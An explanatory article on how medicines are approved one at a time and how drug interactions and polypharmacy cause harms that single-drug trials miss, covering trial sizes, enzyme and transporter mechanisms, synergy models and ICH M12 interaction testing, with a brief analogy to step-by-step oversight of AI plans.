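# Drug interactions and polypharmacy: harms that approving medicines one at a time does not catch

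## How medicines are approved, and what counts as an interaction

A drug interaction occurs when one medicine changes the effect of another taken with it. Polypharmacy means taking several medicines at the same time, usually five or more. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) judge each medicine on its own benefits and risks, but patients take medicines together. Some combinations cause serious harm that neither drug causes alone.

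Regulators approve each medicine individually on the evidence of trials, then collect evidence of harm once the public is using it. People who oversee AI systems work similarly when they approve an AI's plan one step at a time and monitor the results afterwards. Medicine has several decades of experience with this arrangement.

### From the laboratory to the label

Developers first test a new medicine in the laboratory and in animals to look for toxic effects and the doses at which they appear. Those results guide the first doses in humans. To begin human trials in the United States, the developer files an Investigational New Drug application. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to clinical research, the application contains the animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, the plans for the trials and data from any earlier human research. The FDA then has 30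 days to let the trials start or put them on hold.

Human trials generally run in three phases, which US regulations define in eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to some 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, raise the dose and watch for side effects. They also measure how the body breaks down and removes the drug. Phase 2 trials test the drug in patients with the disease, usually no more than several hundred, and provide the first controlled evidence of whether it works and what its common short-term side effects are. Phase 3 trials enroll several hundred to several thousand people and provide the evidence for weighing benefit against risk and for writing the label, the official instructions to doctors for using the drug.

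The FDA's approximate figures imply that about one in fifteen drugs entering human trials gets through all three phases: 70% get through phase 1, 33% of those through phase 2, and 25–30% of the remainder through phase 3. According to the Merck Manual, a medical reference work, the process from early development to approval can take up to ten years.

### What the regulator decides

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works under "the conditions of use prescribed, recommended, or suggested in the labeling", as quoted in Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). Before approving a drug, the FDA must separately find that it is safe for its intended use and that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to a summary of the agency's guidance by the CITI Program, which trains researchers.

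Regulators approve one product, at stated doses, for a stated disease, in a defined population, such as adults with type 2 diabetes. They ask for a programme of interaction tests before approval, and the results can lead to label warnings about particular drugs. The strongest warning is a contraindication, a statement that doctors must not use the medicine in a given situation or with a given drug. But the FDA does not license individual prescriptions, and no regulator approves the full set of medicines a person takes. Doctors and pharmacists make that judgement.

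The amount of trial evidence behind an approval has also been changing. From the 1960s, the FDA generally read the statute as requiring at least two trials, the second to check that the first result was not due to chance. It began making more exceptions in the 1990s. The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) reports that the agency approved roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs on a single study over the previous five years. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 new approvals were most often based on one study.

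In February 2026, FDA leaders who have since left announced that one trial would become the default for proving that a drug works. The draft guidance that followed in June, FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), is non-binding. In Mondaq's interpretation, it treats one trial plus confirmatory evidence as a routine path but not the default. When a developer skips a trial, it also loses the side-effect data that trial would have collected. The draft puts more weight on safety data than its predecessors did, which may offset some of this loss.

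### How many people take a drug before approval

For long-term medicines there is an international yardstick. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and industry agree common standards, adopted its E1 guideline in 1994, and EMA's *ICH E1 Population exposure* still lists it as the version in force. It covers drugs that patients will take for more than six months for diseases that do not threaten life. The US text, FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), sets out these expectations:

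| Exposure before approval | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Any exposure, including short-term | about 1,500 |
| Six months | usually 300 to 600 |
| One year | 100 |

Developers should test a medicine in more people when animal data or related drugs suggest harms that appear late or worsen over time, or when the benefit is small. They may test it in fewer people when the disease is rare.

Under the guideline, trials of this size should identify side effects that affect about 1% of patients within three months, but regulators do not expect them to characterise events rarer than 1 in 1,000. If none of the 100 patients treated for a year suffers a given serious event, the true yearly rate is probably no higher than 3%. This limit comes from the chance of seeing no case among n patients, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true rate is p. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound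 of about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 patients and 0.2%, or 1 in 500, for 1,500 patients.

Even when a programme produces a fair amount of evidence about a new drug, it produces almost none about combining it with any particular other drug. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 1,500 participants also take some second drug. Then 75 people have taken the pair. If none of them is harmed, the same formula gives a true rate of harm among users of the pair that could still be about 4%.

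Detecting an increase in an event that also occurs in untreated people, such as a heart attack, takes far more participants. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues calculated in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (2013) that a trial would need about 23,500 people in each arm to detect a doubling of an event with an incidence of 1 in 1,000, and about 118,000 if the incidence were 1 in 5,000.

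Real programmes fall far short of that. Duijnhoven and colleagues studied the 200 medicines with new active substances that the EU approved centrally between 2000 and 2010. Excluding "orphan" medicines, which treat rare diseases, the median number of people given each medicine before approval was 1,708. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, repeated the count for 498 medicines approved from 2011 to 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan ones, and about half of all the medicines had been given to fewer than 1,000 people before approval.

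The changing mix of medicines probably explains much of the fall in the newer study's yearly median, from about 1,900 people in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards. The median for ordinary medicines is about the same in both studies, while the share of orphan medicines rose from a fifth to just over a third. Missing data explain much of the apparent drop, from 82% to 54%, in the share of ordinary long-term medicines that met the six-month standard. The public assessment reports gave no six-month figure for 57 of the 154 medicines in the newer study, against 6 of 84 in the older one. On the one-year standard, where fewer figures were missing, the share fell only from 80% to 73%.

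### Who the trials leave out

Even these totals overstate how much trials show about patients on many medicines, because trials often exclude such patients, for reasons that are mostly sensible. A trial compares people who take the drug with people who do not, and the comparison is clearest when little else could affect the result. If a woman of 82 with heart failure and eight other prescriptions becomes confused in the sixth week, the cause might be the new drug, one of the eight, her heart, or some mixture. She is also more likely than a healthy 50-year-old to leave the trial early or to die of something unrelated. Taking part could also put her at risk, because early in development nobody knows how the new drug will interact with the ones she already takes.

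Developers also have little need to include her in their trials. Duijnhoven and colleagues observe that the size of a trial programme depends mainly on how many people it takes to show that the drug works. Developers need fewer people to show this when they select who takes part.

Molokhia and Majeed (2017), in *Current and future perspectives on the management of polypharmacy*, write that strict selection has often kept older, frailer patients with several diseases out of trials, and that these patients are the most likely to take many medicines. Hoffmann, Jansen and Glasziou (2018) make the same criticism in *The importance and challenges of shared decision making in older people*. Neither article reports how many people were excluded, and the extent surely varies from drug to drug. Phase 3 trials do include more varied populations than earlier trials, according to the Merck Manual, in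 an attempt to match the way doctors will use the drug.

### An ordinary patient

Molokhia and Majeed give the example of a patient with type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and osteoarthritis. This patient may take one or more drugs to lower blood sugar, an ACE inhibitor and other tablets for blood pressure, a statin for cholesterol, aspirin and a painkiller. These are all common drugs, and together they already amount to polypharmacy by the usual count.

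Suppose the statin is simvastatin, and the patient gets a chest infection and is prescribed the antibiotic clarithromycin. Clarithromycin blocks an enzyme that breaks simvastatin down, so simvastatin builds up in the blood and can damage the muscles. Severe muscle damage can injure the kidneys. Clarithromycin is the precipitant drug, which causes the interaction, and simvastatin is the object drug, whose level or effect changes. Simvastatin's label lists the combination as a contraindication, so doctors usually stop the statin during the antibiotic course or choose another antibiotic.

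One drug may strengthen or weaken another, or the two together may produce an effect that neither has alone. Doctors sometimes want these effects. Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues (2022), in *A reference set of clinically relevant adverse drug-drug interactions*, point out that the interactions pharmacologists can predict far outnumber those with real consequences for patients.

Polypharmacy has no standard definition. Counting medicines is a crude measure, because a very ill person may do better on ten well-chosen drugs than on four carelessly chosen ones. Molokhia and Majeed therefore repeat a distinction between "appropriate" polypharmacy, in which the prescriptions are based on good evidence or have been carefully adjusted, and "problematic" polypharmacy, in which neither is true or the patient gets no benefit from them.

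Polypharmacy is common. Kontsioti and colleagues cite an estimate that about four in ten people over 65 in the United States took five or more prescription medicines within a month between 2015 and 2018. Two in three took at least three, up from one in three in the early 1990s. British figures are older. An English study found that 17% of primary care patients took five to nine medicines and 9.7% took ten or more. In Scotland, 16.4% of people aged 65 and over were taking ten or more by 2010. Because the trend was steadily upwards, all these figures may well be too low for today.

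Part of the cause is that treatment guidelines mostly deal with one condition at a time, much as approvals mostly deal with one medicine. Hoffmann and colleagues describe an exercise in which the geriatrician Cynthia Boyd and her co-workers took a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with five common conditions and followed the guideline for each. This would have put her on 12 medicines in 19 daily doses, a combination that no guideline covered.

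### Approval first, surveillance afterwards

Regulators know that approval leaves most of this unresolved. Biotility's *drug development overview*, a University of Florida teaching text, states that complete knowledge of a drug's safety is impossible at that point. A second stage, called pharmacovigilance, therefore detects and assesses harms from medicines, mainly after approval. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, researchers search health records, and regulators can change the label or withdraw the product. Bouwman and colleagues examined 498 medicines and found that 82% reached the EU market with plans for safety work beyond the routine kind.

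Regulators make a policy choice about how much evidence to require before approval and how much to leave until later, and their choices differ in the E1 guideline. Japan accepted data on as few as 500 people because it required surveillance after marketing. The United States and Japan wanted the one-year data before approval, while the EU let companies submit them afterwards. Duijnhoven and colleagues argue that the long-term numbers are too small and would raise them to between 1,000 and 1,500 people. They concede that larger trials cost a great deal and could delay patients' access to useful drugs.

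Larger trials would help only a little in detecting harms from combinations. If 5% of a trial's participants take a second drug, a developer would need to enrol 30,000 people to observe 1,500 users of that pair, and the result would apply only to that pair. A successful drug reaches that many people within months of launch, which is the best argument for surveillance after approval. However, those people are exposed to the risk before anyone has measured it.

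Fixed-dose combinations are an exception to approving medicines one at a time. They put two or more active ingredients into one product at set doses, as many HIV and blood pressure tablets do, and regulators judge the combination itself. US rules require that each ingredient contribute to the claimed effect and that the whole be safe and effective for a significant group of patients who need the ingredients together. Companies can also develop two new drugs as a pair, and the FDA issued guidance on this in 2013.

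The COVID-19 treatment Paxlovid combines nirmatrelvir, which acts against the virus, with ritonavir, which blocks the enzyme that would otherwise clear nirmatrelvir too quickly. This interaction is deliberate, and regulators assessed the two drugs together. But ritonavir also slows the removal of many other medicines a patient may be taking, such as simvastatin, and Paxlovid's US label carries the FDA's most prominent form of warning about these interactions.

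## How two drugs that are safe alone cause harm together

Ritonavir and clarithromycin both raise the amount of other drugs in the blood. This is a pharmacokinetic interaction, in which one drug changes how much of another reaches the body or how fast the body removes it. In a pharmacodynamic interaction, two drugs act on the same organ or function, so their effects add, multiply or cancel even when the blood contains the intended amount of each drug.

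A dose that is safe alone can become unsafe if a second drug either changes how fast the body processes the first or acts on the same organ.

### From the gut to the kidney

A swallowed drug must dissolve and cross the gut wall to reach the blood. Itraconazole capsules, used against fungal infections, need acid to dissolve, so omeprazole, which suppresses stomach acid, reduces their absorption. Calcium, iron and antacids bind the antibiotic ciprofloxacin in the gut, and the body cannot absorb the bound drug. Taking ciprofloxacin several hours apart from them largely avoids this. Metoclopramide, an anti-sickness drug, makes the stomach empty sooner, so paracetamol taken with it reaches the blood faster.

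The gut wall also contains transporters, proteins that carry drugs across cell membranes. One of them, P-glycoprotein, pumps some drugs back into the gut. Clarithromycin blocks this pump, so more of the heart medicine digoxin enters the blood. The tuberculosis drug rifampicin makes the gut produce more of the pump, which lowers digoxin levels.

Blood from the gut then passes through the liver, where most drug breakdown takes place. Cytochrome P450 (CYP) enzymes do much of it. Humans have 57 of these enzymes, but about a dozen account for nearly all the drug breakdown they do. *Evaluation of Pharmacokinetic Drug–Drug Interactions* (Peng, Cheng and Xie, 2021) cites estimates that CYP enzymes break down about 45% of marketed drugs and 70–80% of drugs in clinical use. On either estimate, many unrelated medicines depend on the same few enzymes. CYP3A4 is the one most often involved in interactions.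 It is also found in the gut wall, where it breaks down part of a dose before the drug reaches the blood.

Blocking an enzyme usually strengthens the effect of the drug it breaks down, but some drugs are inactive until an enzyme converts them. Codeine relieves pain mainly because the enzyme CYP2D6 turns part of it into morphine. A patient who also takes a drug that blocks CYP2D6 gets less relief and may take more codeine to compensate.

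A drug has to enter liver cells before the liver can break it down, and some drugs need transporters to get in. The transplant drug ciclosporin blocks one of these, OATP1B1, so statins that would have entered the liver stay in the blood. Peng and colleagues attribute more than half of severe transporter interactions (those that change exposure more than fivefold) to blocked uptake into the liver. P-glycoprotein also helps keep drugs out of the brain, so blocking it there can change how much of a drug enters the brain while barely changing the level in the blood.

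The kidneys remove many drugs in the urine, partly through transporters. The diabetes drug metformin leaves the body this way, and the antibiotic trimethoprim and the heartburn drug cimetidine block MATE1, one of the transporters it uses. A second drug can also speed up excretion. Sodium bicarbonate makes the urine less acidic, which helps the kidneys remove aspirin, and doctors use this interaction to treat aspirin overdoses.

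### How quickly an interaction begins and fades

The most common form of enzyme inhibition is reversible. The precipitant drug occupies the site where the enzyme would process the object drug, then comes off unchanged. Inhibition starts within hours of the precipitant's first dose and lasts as long as the precipitant stays in the body, as Lee, Beers and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Review of CYP-Mediated Drug Interactions*. The level of the object drug changes more slowly. Because the body takes longer to clear each dose, a drug taken daily can keep accumulating for days after the enzyme has slowed down.

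Clarithromycin has a more lasting effect on CYP3A4. The enzyme converts the drug into a product that stays attached and disables the enzyme, a process called inactivation. Activity then returns mainly as the liver makes new enzyme. Lee and colleagues give a half-life of 20 to 50 hours for this recovery, depending on the enzyme and the inhibitor. Peng and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how fast the liver naturally loses CYP3A4, and report rates of 0.0077 to 0.03 per hour, which correspond to half-lives of 90 and 23 hours.

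Inactivation builds up faster than it fades. The liver makes an enzyme at a steady rate and loses it at a natural rate, k_deg. An inactivating drug adds a second rate of loss, k_obs. The amount of working enzyme falls to k_deg/(k_deg + k_obs) of normal, approaching that level at the rate k_deg + k_obs. Once the drug is gone, the enzyme recovers at the slower rate k_deg.

Suppose the enzyme's natural half-life is 35 hours and the drug destroys it four times as fast as it naturally decays. Activity falls to a fifth of normal, getting halfway to that level in 7 hours, but takes 35 hours to regain half of what it lost. The patient on simvastatin therefore remains in danger after the antibiotic is gone. Using Lee and colleagues' range of half-lives, the liver would still not have regained between a fifth and a half of the lost activity two days after clarithromycin has left the body.

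Some drugs have the opposite effect and make the body produce more enzyme, which is called induction. Rifampicin binds to PXR, a receptor in liver cells that switches on the genes for CYP3A4 and several related enzymes. The body then breaks down the object drug faster, and the drug may stop working. Lee and colleagues cite patients whose diabetes tablets lowered their blood sugar less while they took rifampicin.

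Induction develops slowly because cells have to build up new protein. To measure its full effect, researchers typically give the inducing drug for 7 to 14 days first, according to ICH's *Drug Interaction Studies* (2024), the international guideline on such tests. Induction also fades slowly, because the extra enzyme has to break down after the inducer is gone. With the half-lives Peng and colleagues report, about 94% of the extra enzyme would disappear in 4 to 15 days.

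This delay creates a danger at the end of treatment. A doctor may raise the dose of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, because rifampicin has weakened it. When the patient finishes the rifampicin, the enzyme returns to normal over the following weeks, and the raised dose becomes an overdose that can cause bleeding.

### How far exposure rises

Pharmacologists measure exposure as the area under the curve (AUC) of a drug's concentration in the blood over time. The exposure ratio (AUCR) is the object drug's AUC with the precipitant divided by its AUC alone. For reversible inhibition in the liver, we can derive this ratio in a few steps.

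Take a swallowed drug that only the liver removes. Its exposure is

AUC = Fa × Fh × dose / CLh

where Fa is the fraction absorbed, Fh is the fraction that survives its first pass through the liver, and CLh is the volume of blood the liver clears of the drug per unit of time. In the standard model of the liver, which Peng and colleagues use, both Fh and CLh depend on three quantities: the liver's blood flow Q, the fraction fu of the drug that is not bound to blood proteins, and the enzymes' own capacity to remove the drug, CLint.

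Fh = Q / (Q + fu × CLint)

CLh = Q × fu × CLint / (Q + fu × CLint)

Dividing Fh by CLh gives 1/(fu × CLint). Blood flow cancels, so AUC = Fa × dose/(fu × CLint). If the inhibitor changes neither absorption nor binding, AUCR is the enzymes' capacity without it divided by their capacity with it.

Now suppose that one enzyme accounts for a fraction fm of this capacity. While the object drug's concentration is low, the enzyme's contribution is Vmax/Km, where Vmax is its top speed and Km is the concentration at which it reaches half that speed. A competing inhibitor multiplies Km by 1 + I/Ki. Here I is the concentration of unbound inhibitor at the enzyme, and Ki, the inhibition constant, is the concentration that halves the enzyme's contribution. That contribution therefore falls from fm to fm/(1 + I/Ki), while the other routes still contribute 1 − fm. Dividing the original total of 1 by the new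 total gives

AUCR = 1 / ( fm/(1 + I/Ki) + (1 − fm) )

The same dose of a precipitant can raise exposure to one drug much more than another, depending on how much each drug relies on the inhibited enzyme for its removal. If I/Ki is 9, the enzyme works at a tenth of its normal rate. A drug that depends on the enzyme for 95% of its removal then has an AUCR of 1/(0.095 + 0.05), or about 6.9. A drug that depends on it for 50% has an AUCR of 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8.

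Exposure cannot rise above 1/(1 − fm) times its normal level, however strong the inhibitor, because the other routes keep working. The table below adds three real drugs to the two made-up ones. The real drugs' fm values are those used in *Inhibitory effects of Δ8-tetrahydrocannabinol on major hepatic cytochrome P450 enzymes*, a laboratory study of a cannabis compound, and the ratios follow from the formula.

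| Object drug | fm | AUCR when I/Ki = 9 | Highest possible AUCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up drug with other routes | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Warfarin | 0.91 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Midazolam (a sedative) | 0.93 | 6.1 | 14 |
| Made-up drug with one main route | 0.95 | 6.9 | 20 |
| Diclofenac (a painkiller) | 0.98 | 8.5 | 50 |

The values in the last column change greatly between an fm of 0.95 and one of 0.98, and measurement error could easily account for that difference in fm. Predictions are therefore least certain for drugs with one dominant route, where they matter most. Lee and colleagues write that companies often modify a drug's structure to make it less dependent on a single enzyme. This protects against interactions only while the drug's other routes keep working, and a third drug may block them.

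The formula covers only the liver. For a drug such as midazolam, which CYP3A4 also breaks down in the gut wall, ICH multiplies the ratio by a similar term for the gut. The cannabis study assumes that 51% of absorbed midazolam gets through the gut wall intact. If an inhibitor cut CYP3A4 activity to a tenth of normal in the gut as well as the liver, the gut term would be about 1.8, and total exposure would rise about elevenfold instead of sixfold.

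The formula also works for the kidneys with small changes. *Mechanistic in vitro studies confirm that inhibition of the renal apical efflux* attributes the rise in metformin to blocked MATE1 pumps, not to altered absorption. The study predicts the size of the rise by replacing fm with the fraction of metformin that leaves through the kidney's transporters. This fraction was 0.66 in intravenous studies, so a complete block would raise exposure about 2.9-fold. It was 0.39 in studies of oral metformin, which would mean only a 1.6-fold rise.

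Peng and colleagues warn that these simple formulas tend to overestimate interactions, because users usually enter the inhibitor's peak concentration as if it lasted all day. The formulas also give an average, although two patients taking the same two drugs can have quite different amounts of the enzyme. Companies increasingly use computer models that simulate these differences and how the concentrations of both drugs change over time.

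### From exposure to injury

Whether a rise in exposure harms a patient depends on the drug's safety margin, the gap between the exposure that treats the disease and the exposure that does harm. ICH describes "no-effect boundaries", a range within which a change in exposure is too small to require action, such as lowering the dose. The width of this range can vary from drug to drug.

Suppose the share of patients a drug injures follows an S-shaped curve common in pharmacology, x³/(4³ + x³), where x is exposure as a multiple of normal. At normal exposure, the drug injures about 1.5% of patients. A 1.8-fold rise in exposure brings this to 8%, and a 6.9-fold rise to 84%. If the drug's safety margin were ten times as wide, so that 40 replaced 4 in the formula, it would injure only about 0.5% of patients after the same 6.9-fold rise.

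Warfarin, digoxin, lithium and ciclosporin all have a narrow margin between an effective level and a harmful one, so doctors check their levels or effects with blood tests. Some patients also start closer to the harmful level. If poor kidney function has already raised a woman's digoxin to 1.5 times the usual level, an interaction that doubles it takes her to three times the usual level.

The margin between safe and harmful levels of a drug may not be apparent while people take it alone. Terfenadine, an antihistamine, seemed safe because the liver normally broke down almost all of it before it could reach the heart. The danger appeared when people also took drugs that blocked this breakdown.

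### Two drugs acting on one function

Taken together, opioids and benzodiazepines can stop a person's breathing without either drug changing the level of the other in the body. Opioids such as morphine relieve pain by activating µ-opioid receptors. Benzodiazepines such as diazepam relieve anxiety by strengthening the effect of GABA, a chemical that makes nerve cells less active. The nerve cells that control breathing have receptors for both, as Matos, Bankes and colleagues (2020) explain in *Opioids, Polypharmacy, and Drug Interactions*. Opioids act on the brainstem, which sets the rhythm of breathing, while benzodiazepines make each breath shallower. Both can also obstruct the upper airway.

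We can estimate the combined effect of an opioid and a benzodiazepine by assuming that each affects a different part of breathing. A resting adult might breathe 7 litres of air a minute, in 14 breaths of half a litre each. If the opioid cuts the number of breaths by 30%, the person still gets 4.9 litres, and the same is true if the benzodiazepine cuts the size of each breath by 30%. Together they leave 3.4 litres, about half the normal amount. Carbon dioxide then builds up in the blood. Normally this would make the person breathe harder or wake up, but opioids weaken the urge to breathe and sedation makes waking less likely.

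In a pharmacodynamic interaction, a blood test might find both drugs at ordinary levels. Laboratory tests on liver enzymes would not reveal the problem either, since neither drug needs to affect how the body removes the other. Peng and colleagues note that these interactions need case-by-case evaluation. An enzyme test can rule out a whole group of interactions at once, but no comparable test covers everything two drugs might do to the same organ.

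Serotonin syndrome arises in a similar way. Nerve cells release serotonin to signal to one another, then take most of it back up, and an enzyme called monoamine oxidase breaks it down. Monoamine oxidase inhibitors, an older group of antidepressants, block this breakdown. Pethidine, an opioid painkiller known as meperidine in the United States, slows the reuptake. When a patient takes both, serotonin can build up between the cells. This can cause agitation, sweating, muscle jerks and a dangerously high temperature, and some patients die.

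Several of the older monoamine oxidase inhibitors disable the enzyme permanently, so patients have to avoid pethidine for about two weeks after stopping them. A doctor who checks only the current prescriptions could miss this interaction.

The two kinds of interaction often occur in the same pair of drugs. Matos and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient who takes the opioid tramadol with the antidepressant fluoxetine. Both drugs increase serotonin's effects, which can cause serotonin syndrome. Fluoxetine also blocks CYP2D6, the enzyme that turns tramadol into its stronger painkilling form. Unconverted tramadol, the form that raises serotonin, builds up while the patient's pain gets worse. If the patient then takes more tramadol, the risk of serotonin syndrome rises again.

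A more common example is taking warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, which raises the risk of bleeding. In *Advancing drug-drug interactions research*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this risk both to slower breakdown of warfarin and to the painkillers' effect on platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot. Painkillers differ in how much they slow the breakdown of warfarin, but they affect platelets even when warfarin levels do not change.

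Pharmacodynamic effects can also cancel each other out. Ibuprofen makes the kidneys retain salt and water, which works against many blood pressure tablets. A patient with high blood pressure and osteoarthritis, like the one described earlier, may then seem to need a stronger blood pressure drug when the simpler remedy is a different painkiller.

### What counts as more than expected

Doctors and researchers often say that two drugs together do more harm than expected. To test such a claim, they must first decide how much harm to expect if the drugs did not interact. This is hard to decide, and different answers can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data.

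Suppose drug A alone makes 25 of 100 patients severely drowsy, and drug B alone does the same. If all 100 take both drugs, the additive model predicts 50 drowsy patients. Bliss independence treats the two effects as independent chances, so drug A affects 25 patients and drug B adds a quarter of the other 75, or 18.75, for a total of 43.75. In general, if the chances are a and b, the additive model predicts a + b and Bliss independence predicts a + b − ab. The difference, ab, is the share of patients whom each drug would make drowsy on its own, and the additive model counts them twice.

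Suppose that a trial finds 47 drowsy patients. The same count makes the drugs synergistic by the Bliss standard, meaning that they do more together than expected, but antagonistic by the additive standard, meaning that they do less.

The two models give nearly the same predictions for rare harms. If each drug harms 1 patient in 1,000, the additive model predicts 2 per 1,000 and Bliss independence predicts 1.999. The difference therefore matters mainly for common effects, such as drowsiness, and for laboratory experiments in which drugs kill a large share of cells.

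Adding effects can give impossible results, since two drugs that each affect 60% of patients would together affect 120%. *Analysis of drug combinations* (Foucquier and Guedj, 2015) describes a problem with both models that arises when a drug's effect rises steeply with dose. In its example, 4 units of a drug produce 25% of the maximum effect and 8 units produce 91%. If the 8 units were divided equally between two tubes labelled as different drugs, the drug would count as strongly synergistic with itself under both models.

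Siegfried Loewe's method, from the 1920s, avoids this by adding doses instead of effects. It converts the dose of drug B into the amount of drug A that would replace it, adds that to the dose of A, and uses A's dose curve to find the expected effect. For the two tubes, it correctly predicts 91%. Doctors do something similar when they convert a patient's various opioids into an equivalent dose of morphine.

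Researchers have long disagreed about whether the Loewe or the Bliss standard is better. *A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations* simulated pairs that do not interact by the Loewe standard. By the Bliss standard, the pairs looked antagonistic when the dose-response curves were shallow and synergistic when they were steep. *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence* defends Bliss, arguing that nobody in practice tests a drug against itself. That is fair, but the argument does not apply to two different drugs that act the same way, such as two opioids.

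Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024) give a more convincing answer in *The many dimensions of combination therapy*. They found from the original papers that Loewe was writing about drugs that act at the same site, and Bliss about poisons with different actions. They also cite simulations of drugs binding to their targets, in which Loewe's method worked for drugs that share a target and a version of Bliss's method worked for drugs with separate targets. On this view, Loewe's method suits two opioids, while an opioid with a benzodiazepine is closer to the case Bliss described.

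None of these methods measures danger. ICH counts an interaction as clinically relevant when the drugs raise greater concerns about safety, effectiveness or tolerability together than alone. In the breathing example, each drug alone reduced the air a person breathes by 30%, and the two together reduced it by 51%. The additive model predicts 60% and Bliss independence predicts 51%, so the pair is antagonistic under the additive model and does not interact under Bliss independence, even though the patient is breathing about half the normal amount of air.

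## What regulators test about interactions before approval

Before a new drug is approved, its developers run laboratory and clinical studies of how it affects the body's removal of other drugs, and how other drugs affect its own removal. They do not test it with every medicine a patient might also take, because if there were, say, 1,500 medicines on the market, each new drug would need 1,500 clinical studies. Instead, they test it against a short list of enzymes and transporters. From the results, they and the regulators infer how it would probably interact with drugs it has never been given with.

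ICH adopted M12, its guideline on drug interaction studies, in May 2024 to remove the remaining differences between regional guidelines. FDA published the US version, *M12 Drug Interaction Studies* (2024), that August. It replaced two FDA guidances from January 2020 (Heymann, 2024, *ICH M12 Drug Interaction Studies Final Guidance*).

### Ruling out interactions in the laboratory

Researchers study whether other drugs affect a new drug (the new drug as object) and whether it affects them (the new drug as precipitant). To study it as an object, they mainly need to learn how the body gets rid of it. They mix the drug with liver preparations or single enzymes to see which ones break it down, usually starting with the seven CYP enzymes most often involved. They also run a mass balance study, in which volunteers take a dose, usually radioactively labeled, and researchers measure how much leaves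 the body by each route. ICH recommends having these results before phase 3.

A drug generally needs a clinical interaction study for any enzyme that accounts for at least 25% of its elimination. Blocking an enzyme can multiply exposure by at most 1/(1 − fm), where fm is the fraction of elimination the enzyme accounts for. At 25%, complete blockage raises exposure by only a third, so the threshold is sensible.

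To test whether the new drug blocks the removal of others, researchers measure its Ki for each of the same seven enzymes. They compare this with the peak concentration of unbound drug in the blood at the highest recommended dose. If the peak divided by Ki is below 0.02, developers can rule out reversible inhibition in the liver without a clinical study. Under the exposure-ratio formula, a value of 0.02 would raise another drug's exposure by at most 2%. This wide margin is useful because an inhibitor can be more concentrated in the liver than in the blood. If its concentration in the liver were ten times higher, exposure would still rise by at most 20%.

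The gut wall needs a separate calculation, since a swallowed drug reaches it before the blood has diluted the dose. Developers divide the largest dose by 250 millilitres, about a glass of water. They can rule out inhibition of CYP3A4 in the gut if the resulting concentration is less than ten times Ki.

For drugs that inactivate an enzyme, the cutoff uses the two rates of loss described earlier, k_deg and k_obs. Developers calculate k_obs at five times the drug's peak unbound concentration and can rule out a problem if (k_obs + k_deg)/k_deg is below 1.25, which means more than 80% of the enzyme would still be working.

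To test for induction, researchers expose liver cells from at least three donors to the drug. They then measure messenger RNA, the gene copies that cells use to make protein. If the RNA for an enzyme increases with the drug's concentration and at least doubles in one donor's cells, ICH recommends further investigation.

The guideline also covers nine transporters, and ICH says the cutoffs for them rest on limited published data. Developers should also test the drug's breakdown products if these circulate in large enough amounts. A breakdown product can inhibit an enzyme even when the original drug does not.

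These results affect who can join clinical trials. Until developers know which enzymes remove the new drug, they may have to exclude patients taking medicines that block or induce the enzymes likely to be involved. Early laboratory work can therefore make later trials more like ordinary practice.

A drug that fails one of the cutoffs may still be harmless. Developers can put the laboratory measurements into a fuller version of the exposure-ratio formula, with terms for inactivation, induction and the gut wall. If the predicted ratio is between 0.80 and 1.25, ICH considers the risk low and asks for no further study of the drug's effect on that enzyme. When a drug both inhibits and induces an enzyme, developers should also calculate each effect alone, because overestimating one could hide the other. ICH acknowledges that the method can raise false alarms, which is probably better at this stage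 than missing a real interaction.

### Testing with index drugs

If an interaction still looks possible, developers usually run a clinical study with an index drug, a medicine whose interactions pharmacologists already understand well. They choose one that should show the largest effect. To learn whether a new drug inhibits the enzyme CYP3A4, they can give it with midazolam, which the body relies heavily on CYP3A4 to clear. To learn how far the new drug depends on CYP3A4, they can give it with itraconazole, a strong inhibitor, and in a separate study with rifampicin, a strong inducer.

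Most participants are healthy volunteers. As far as possible, they avoid other medicines, herbal supplements, alcohol, tobacco and fruit juices that could alter the result. Each volunteer normally takes the object drug alone, then with the highest recommended dose of the precipitant. According to FDA's *M12 Drug Interaction Studies Questions and Answers* (2024), a typical study has about 12 to 20 participants. The guidance is advisory, so developers can use another approach if it satisfies the law.

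Interaction studies can be small because every participant provides a measurement. Suppose a person's exposure to a drug varies by about 25% from one occasion to the next, and 16 volunteers take part. If adding a second drug doubles their exposure on average, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of exposure with the second drug to exposure without it runs from about 1.7 to 2.3. The study would clearly show that the interaction exists, but very little about how often the higher exposure injures someone.

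The size of the change in a sensitive index drug determines the precipitant's class:

| Class | Inhibitor: exposure to the index drug rises | Inducer: exposure to the index drug falls |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.25-fold to less than 2-fold | 20% to less than 50% |
| Moderate | 2-fold to less than 5-fold | 50% to less than 80% |
| Strong | 5-fold or more | 80% or more |

Regulators use these classes to deal with the large number of possible combinations. Suppose a new drug raises midazolam exposure sixfold, which makes it a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor. Simvastatin also depends on CYP3A4, so the new drug's label can warn against taking the two together even if nobody has ever done so. The same warning can cover other drugs that depend on the enzyme, including drugs that reach the market later. The developers of those later drugs test them with a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor and can apply the result to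 all CYP3A4 inhibitors of equal strength.

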